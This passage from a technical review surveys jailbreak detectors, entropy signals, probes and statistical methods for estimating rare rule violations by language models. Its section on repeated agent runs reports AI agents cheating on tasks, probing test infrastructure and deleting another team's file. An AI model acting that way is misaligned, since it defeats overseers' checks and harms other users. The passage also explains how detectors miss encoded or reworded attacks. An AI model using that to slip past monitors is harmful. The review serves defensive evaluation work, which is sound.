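Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy in Gemma. Applying Gemma's direction to Llama would reduce the AUROC from 0.94 to about 0.06. The method needs no training, but it needs labelled prompts to establish the direction for each model. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could change that direction.

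They conclude that the trend carries most of the useful signal. At the same layer, average entropy separated AdvBench from UltraChat with an AUROC of 0.889 on Qwen but only 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma. Their results for other layers support this conclusion less clearly. At the last layer they tested, average entropy reached 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, compared with 0.865 and 0.929 for monotonicity. On Gemma, maximum entropy reached 0.86, higher than monotonicity or Kendall's τ at any layer. None of these layer-by-layer figures is below 0.5, which suggests that the figures use whichever direction worked better for each dataset. If so, they overstate the performance of measures whose direction varies. Even so, the level of entropy seems more informative than the paper's conclusion implies.

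The poor results on look-alike prompts matter more for a detector, because harmless prompts in those tests usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. For Llama on StrongREJECT, monotonicity scored only 0.090. The look-alikes included requests to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and to write a fictional biography of an identity thief. Nikolenko and colleagues describe the drop as a diagnostic finding and argue that most prompts in ordinary use are routine. They also accept that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. Differences in length or topic might also explain some of the high scores, and the researchers leave comparisons with such simple measures to future work.

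The study subtitled *Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics* used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreak prompts, and a well-trained assistant would usually refuse such requests. The Llama and Gemma models were base models, which had not been trained to refuse. The researchers also didn't check whether any model answered the requests. Their results therefore show that entropy inside a model can separate some collections of harmful and harmless prompts, but not that it can detect a jailbreak.

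### Agreement and the consistency confound

Sampling several replies to the same prompt can help detect attacks without access to a model's probabilities. If an attack creates a conflict between safety training and the request, the model might refuse in some replies, answer in others and hedge in the rest. Semantic entropy would then be high.

*The Consistency Confound* (2025) tested whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks. Trehan and Chopra estimate in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. The agents first set out to show that semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks. When it couldn't, they changed the project into a study of why it failed.

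Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmBench across Llama and Qwen models. Simpler measures of how much the replies varied did better. Between 73% and 97% of the misses occurred because well-trained models gave nearly the same refusal every time, which made semantic entropy low. The paper calls this the consistency confound. It is a case of the response homogenization that Liu found in trained assistants.

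Most of these misses did no harm because the model refused, so they count as errors only if the aim is to detect every harmful prompt. For an operator who wants to prevent harmful answers, the dangerous misses are prompts that the model answers every time. Semantic entropy is low for those prompts too, so it can detect only attacks that sometimes fail.

The study used a version of semantic entropy that compares embeddings instead of testing whether replies imply one another, and the results changed sharply with its settings. Another version might miss fewer prompts. The agents also failed to notice some degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results until people intervened. The paper passed a code audit and review by one human and three AI reviewers at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Still, the explanation doesn't depend much on the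 exact figures, because any measure of disagreement will be low when a model always refuses.

Later detectors do not rely on agreement alone. *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025) compares replies with the safe behaviour expected of the model, using a score that accounts for negation, and flags unusual replies. Because this method compares what the replies say, it can distinguish consistent refusals from consistent harmful answers. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid repeated sampling by training probes on the model's activations to estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak before the reply begins.

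### Learning what an attack looks like

Probes can score very high on prompts similar to their training data and still fail on different ones, as they did with unfamiliar kinds of instruction. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven open models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections. One classifier for Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on familiar material but recognised only 0.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests.

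To test what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar material, which also suggests that the probes relied on wording.

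A detector can score well on some tests by recognising an attack's format. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* with text encodings such as base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A measure of how evenly a prompt used different characters, which needed no language model, scored at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.50 to 0.52.

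FJD's results on Cipher may have the same problem. If all the attacks are encoded and all the harmless prompts are in plain English, a detector can score well by recognising encoded text, but it would then block a harmless encoded message.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

A detector's threshold can fail on new prompts even when its ranking still works. Luo and colleagues trained their detector on one collection of prompts and tested it on WildJailbreak. The AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, which is still fairly good, but with the threshold unchanged, the F1 score fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Adjusting the threshold raised F1 to 0.664.

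This may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. They reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, and many of their classifiers labelled nearly everything in the new collections harmless. Some of those classifiers might still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but that would be little help to an operator without labelled examples to correct the threshold.

An operator could instead set the threshold so that it flags only, say, 5% of known harmless prompts, but new harmless prompts may score differently. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* tested five detectors, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. None of the detectors guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms. At their default thresholds, they flagged between 5% and 92% of the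 paraphrases.

Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, which guarantees a maximum false-alarm rate if a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are statistically interchangeable. The observed false-alarm rate fell to 11–23%, but the share of JailbreakBench prompts that the detectors caught also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five detectors caught only 10–14%, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts. Much of their apparent success at the default thresholds had come from rejecting many prompts of both kinds.

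### Detecting an attack or predicting a violation

A detector estimates whether a prompt is an attack. An operator who wants to know whether the rule will hold needs the adherence rate on that prompt, which also depends on the model. A strong model may refuse a crude attack every time, and a weak one may answer a harmful request that contains no attack. Larsen's tests of four open models included dozens of cases in which a model answered such a request in full all 20 times.

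Luo and colleagues tested whether a harmfulness score also predicts which attacks will succeed. Their method, Active Attention Probing, inserts a short learned sequence near the start of the input, in the system prompt section. It then measures how strongly the model attends to that sequence when the model reaches the end of the prompt. The sequence is always in the same place, so rewording the user's request doesn't change where the method measures attention. A classifier converts the attention values into a harmfulness score.

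The main experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and a version wrapped in a jailbreak template. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 5% to 27%. The score still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, though its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.220, meaning that in 78% of pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the successful one received the less harmful score.

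This reversal would make sense if some of what makes the score high also makes the model refuse. An attack that hides that a request is harmful could then lower the score and make the model more likely to answer. Luo and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Four alternative scores, including one based on the logits of refusal words, had the same weakness, with AUROCs of 0.145 to 0.248 for predicting success on the same requests. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, 133 of which succeeded, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.487, no better than guessing. Across three models and seven further attack methods, 12 of 23 results were reversed (clearly below 0.5) and the rest were compatible with guessing.

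A filter based on the harmfulness score would still prevent some harm. With a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts, it stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only four of the 27 that would have succeeded. The share of successes among the attacks that got through therefore rose from 27% to 35%. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack of this kind, the filter would block about 599 of 10,000 prompts, including 564 harmless ones and 31 attacks that would have failed anyway. It would prevent four harmful answers and miss 23.

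Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same attention values to predict whether an attack would succeed, instead of whether a prompt was harmful. Its AUROC was 0.930 on wrapped requests, 0.875 on types of wrapper missing from the training data, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. These results rest on few successes and on an automated judge, and a second judge counted only 14 of the 27 successful attacks as harmful. Training such a classifier also requires attacking the model and checking its answers, which already gives a direct estimate of how often those attacks make it break the rule.

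## How can rare violations be measured when a model looks certain?

An operator can measure rare violations by checking thousands of replies against the rule, or by estimating the chance of a violation from the model's probabilities. Both methods work even when the model looks certain, but the rate they give holds only for prompts like those tested. Entropy is useful mainly for deciding which replies to check most carefully.

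### What a clean test rules out

If a model's violation rate is v, the chance that n independent replies all satisfy the rule is (1 − v)ⁿ. After a test without violations, the 95% upper bound on v is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

v_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent replies, no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per day at that rate, with a million uses |
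|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single violation among the 3,000 replies would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Low rates also add up for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Both calculations fail if violations cluster on certain prompts. Suppose a model always breaks a rule on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. If an operator draws 100 prompts and samples 30 replies to each, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the bad prompts. In that case, the formula would use all 3,000 replies to give an upper bound of 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%. Drawing 3,000 different prompts, with one reply to each, would almost certainly reveal violations.

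An attacker facing the same model gains nothing by repeating one prompt, because it works either the first time or never. Attempts also aren't independent at temperature 0, where repeated replies are nearly identical, or within one conversation, where each reply depends on the earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

### Three replies or ten thousand

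Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled one to five replies per prompt from several small models and counted a jailbreak as successful if any reply was harmful. Sampling more replies revealed more successes. In the models with stronger safety training, successes were so scarce that Luo and Gowda call detecting them a rare-event problem.

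For a Gemma model, only four cases, about 2%, were successes. A detector based on word frequencies ranked them with a moderate AUROC of 0.670, but its average precision was only 0.051. Average precision is the share of flagged cases that were real successes, averaged over thresholds, so roughly 19 of every 20 alarms were false. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only four successes. A second detector, which looked for inconsistency among the replies, caught more successes but raised many false alarms, because harmless replies vary too.

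Luo and Gowda recommend about three replies per prompt, since larger samples added little. That advice suits frequent violations. If a prompt causes a violation 1% of the time, three replies will contain no violations 97% of the time. Three replies have a 95% chance of including a violation only if the rate is at least 63%.

Sampling far more replies reveals many more violations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

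| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the replies, and even a very accurate judge can produce false violations in samples this large. If it wrongly marked one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests that drew only safe replies would still appear in the last column. If such errors are equally common on every model, Olmo's low figure means the judge's error rate can't be much above one in 50,000, which is too low to explain the results for Llama and Qwen.

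Measuring entropy would help little with such requests, because even 1,000 replies would usually contain no violations and so have an adherence entropy of zero.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Log-probabilities make it possible to estimate such low rates without drawing 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws replies from an altered, less safe version of the model and then corrects for the alteration. For k replies y to a prompt x,

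violation rate ≈ (1/k) Σ h(y) · P_original(y | x) / P_altered(y | x)

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. It will appear about 100 times in 500 replies from the altered model, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. In 500 replies from the original model, it would not appear at all 95% of the time.

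To build the altered model, the researchers took the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. They kept the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original after the first tokens. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

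This method requires access to activations and token probabilities, so only the developer could use it on most commercial models. The estimate can also be too low if the altered model rarely writes some kinds of harmful reply that the original produces, and the sample may not show this. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead and periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that look likely to end in a violation.

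An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues found that rewrites not designed as attacks could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

An operator also needs to know how a model will respond to prompts that users haven't sent yet. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early version of this problem in tiny models with one to four layers. They asked how often a random input, such as a string of hexadecimal characters, would make a model output a particular token. The models always chose their most probable token, so output entropy was zero on every input, and whether a model output that token depended only on the input.

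The target probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, counting nearly always gives zero, so it can't distinguish a one-in-ten-billion event from a far rarer one. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and used importance sampling to correct the count. Another extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, which doesn't require finding an example. Both groups beat counting, and the search methods did better than extrapolation.

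The main extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part, producing n² artificial activations from n samples. This works only if the parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, which can bias the result.

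Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare behaviours in full-sized assistants. For each test prompt, they estimated the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then used the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. To do this, they converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), fitted a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and extended the line to rarer prompts.

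For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. Testing 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably find no violations, but the forecast would include a prompt that elicits a violation one time in ten.

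Most of the forecasts used log-probabilities, because a model can compute the probability of a given text in one pass, even if that probability is 10⁻⁸. Direct sampling would need about 300 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing the text once. But a log-probability covers only that one text. The probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions leaves out every other way of wording them, so it understates the violation rate.

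Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

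They also forecast the combined risk over many prompts, which can be high even if each prompt carries little risk. If 500,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 99.3%.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data, although ten points determine it and the largest set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, so the forecasts suit a stable stream of ordinary requests better than a new type of attack.

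### Accepting only the confident replies

An operator who can't make violations rare enough can still choose which replies to use. In selective answering, the system accepts a reply only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. The operator sets the threshold using held-out data with known outcomes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test replies score above 0.8 and 30 of them break the rule, a rate of 5%. Another 100 score between 0.7 and 0.8, and 19 of those break it. To meet a 5% target, the operator has to set the threshold at 0.8, because lowering it to 0.7 would raise the rate to 7%.

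Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, propose a system of this kind called UniCR. It combines token probabilities, entropy, agreement among samples and outside checks, such as test runs of code, into one estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. With a target error rate of 5%, between 4.8% and 5.3% of accepted answers were wrong. The system also outperformed thresholds based on entropy alone. These results are weak evidence because they concern correct answers rather than rules, and because the paper lacks the tables of results it mentions.

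The paper gives two accounts of whether its guarantee holds when prompts change. In the discussion of results, it says the guarantee holds even under extreme distribution shift, though the system may accept far fewer answers. Elsewhere, it says the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that test cases and future cases could swap places without changing any probabilities, and that a sharp shift may violate this condition.

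The second account is right. In the example above, suppose attackers add 100 prompts to the original 1,000, all 100 replies score above 0.8, and 50 of them break the rule. The system now accepts 700 replies, of which 80, or 11.4%, are violations. This is more than double the original violation rate, but the operator gets no warning because the share of replies accepted has risen from 60% to 64%.

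The printed formula for UniCR's guaranteed threshold also seems to be reversed. For a tolerance of 5%, it sets the threshold so low that about 95% of wrong answers would pass. A corrected formula would limit the share of wrong answers that the system accepts, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Selective answering also requires a lot of checking. To show that fewer than 0.1% of accepted replies break a rule, an operator still needs to check about 3,000 accepted replies and find no violations. Any replies used to choose the acceptance threshold don't count toward that total.

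### Repeated runs of agents

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures violations by running AI agents repeatedly. One of its tests records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each variant of a scenario ran five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using.

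Five runs are too few to judge any single variant, since an agent that cheats 1% of the time would pass all five 95% of the time. The average across scenarios is more informative but can hide clustering. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 0.8% average as one that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. The average also has a wide margin of error. Faisal reports 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

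Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models, and reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. The 4,508 participants sent an average of over 1,200 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically anyone who sent that many would have succeeded, but only 1,179 participants did. Some probably sent very few messages, and some were probably much better at attacking models than others. The 2.8% average therefore doesn't describe a typical participant's chances.

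The wording of the rule can also change the rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs under the original prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, but it rose in four models. The 1,518 runs work out to one per combination of model, task and prompt, so each model had only 23 runs per prompt, and some of those increases may be chance. Even a model with no cheating in 23 runs could have a true rate of up to 12%.

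The strict prompt also changed how models cheated, from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. A checker that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

### A protocol for one rule

Suppose a shop's assistant has a system prompt that forbids it to reveal a discount code, and the shop wants to know whether violations occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations. (The figures below are invented.)

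The shop first needs a checker to detect violations. A program can search replies for the code, including versions that are spaced out, reversed or encoded in base64, and a second model can look for hints. To test the checker, the shop plants 200 violations among other replies, and the checker finds 180, or 90%. A person reads every reply it flags, because real violations are so rare that even a few false alarms could outnumber them.

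To estimate the violation rate in ordinary use, the shop draws 3,400 different conversations from its records and generates one new reply to each, using the same model, prompt and sampling settings that customers get. If the checker finds no violations, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.09%, or just under 0.1% after dividing by 0.9 to account for violations the checker misses.

The shop next writes 100 requests for the code itself, each in ten versions that include rewordings, other languages and longer conversations, and samples 20 replies to each version. Because the 20,000 replies are not independent, it should count either the requests that ever lead to a violation or those that pass in all ten versions, as the reliable@k score does. Even if none of the 100 requests leads to a violation, up to 3% of similar requests could still regularly lead to one.

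Entropy can then help the shop find violations that the checker missed. People can't read all 20,000 replies, but they might manage 4,000. The shop ranks the 1,000 prompt versions by semantic entropy and has people read 2,000 replies from the top 200 versions and 2,000 chosen at random from the other 800. Suppose they find 40 missed violations in the first group (2%) and two in the second (0.1%). The top 200 versions have 4,000 replies in total and the others 16,000, so the estimate is 80 + 16 = 96 missed violations, or 0.48% of all replies. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 42 out of 4,000, or 1.05%.

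In this example, reading the high-entropy replies found violations 20 times as fast, but reading only those would have missed about a sixth of the violations. The missed violations would include all those from any version on which the assistant reveals the code every time. Larsen's Safety Stability Index would also rate such a version as perfectly stable.

The shop should report results for hostile prompts separately, because no random sample represents what attackers will try next. It can have people attack the assistant, let them adjust their prompts after each failed attempt, and report how many attempts or hours the first successful attack took. It should repeat these tests whenever the model, system prompt or sampling settings change. Customers' requests change too, so it should check a new random sample of real conversations every month.
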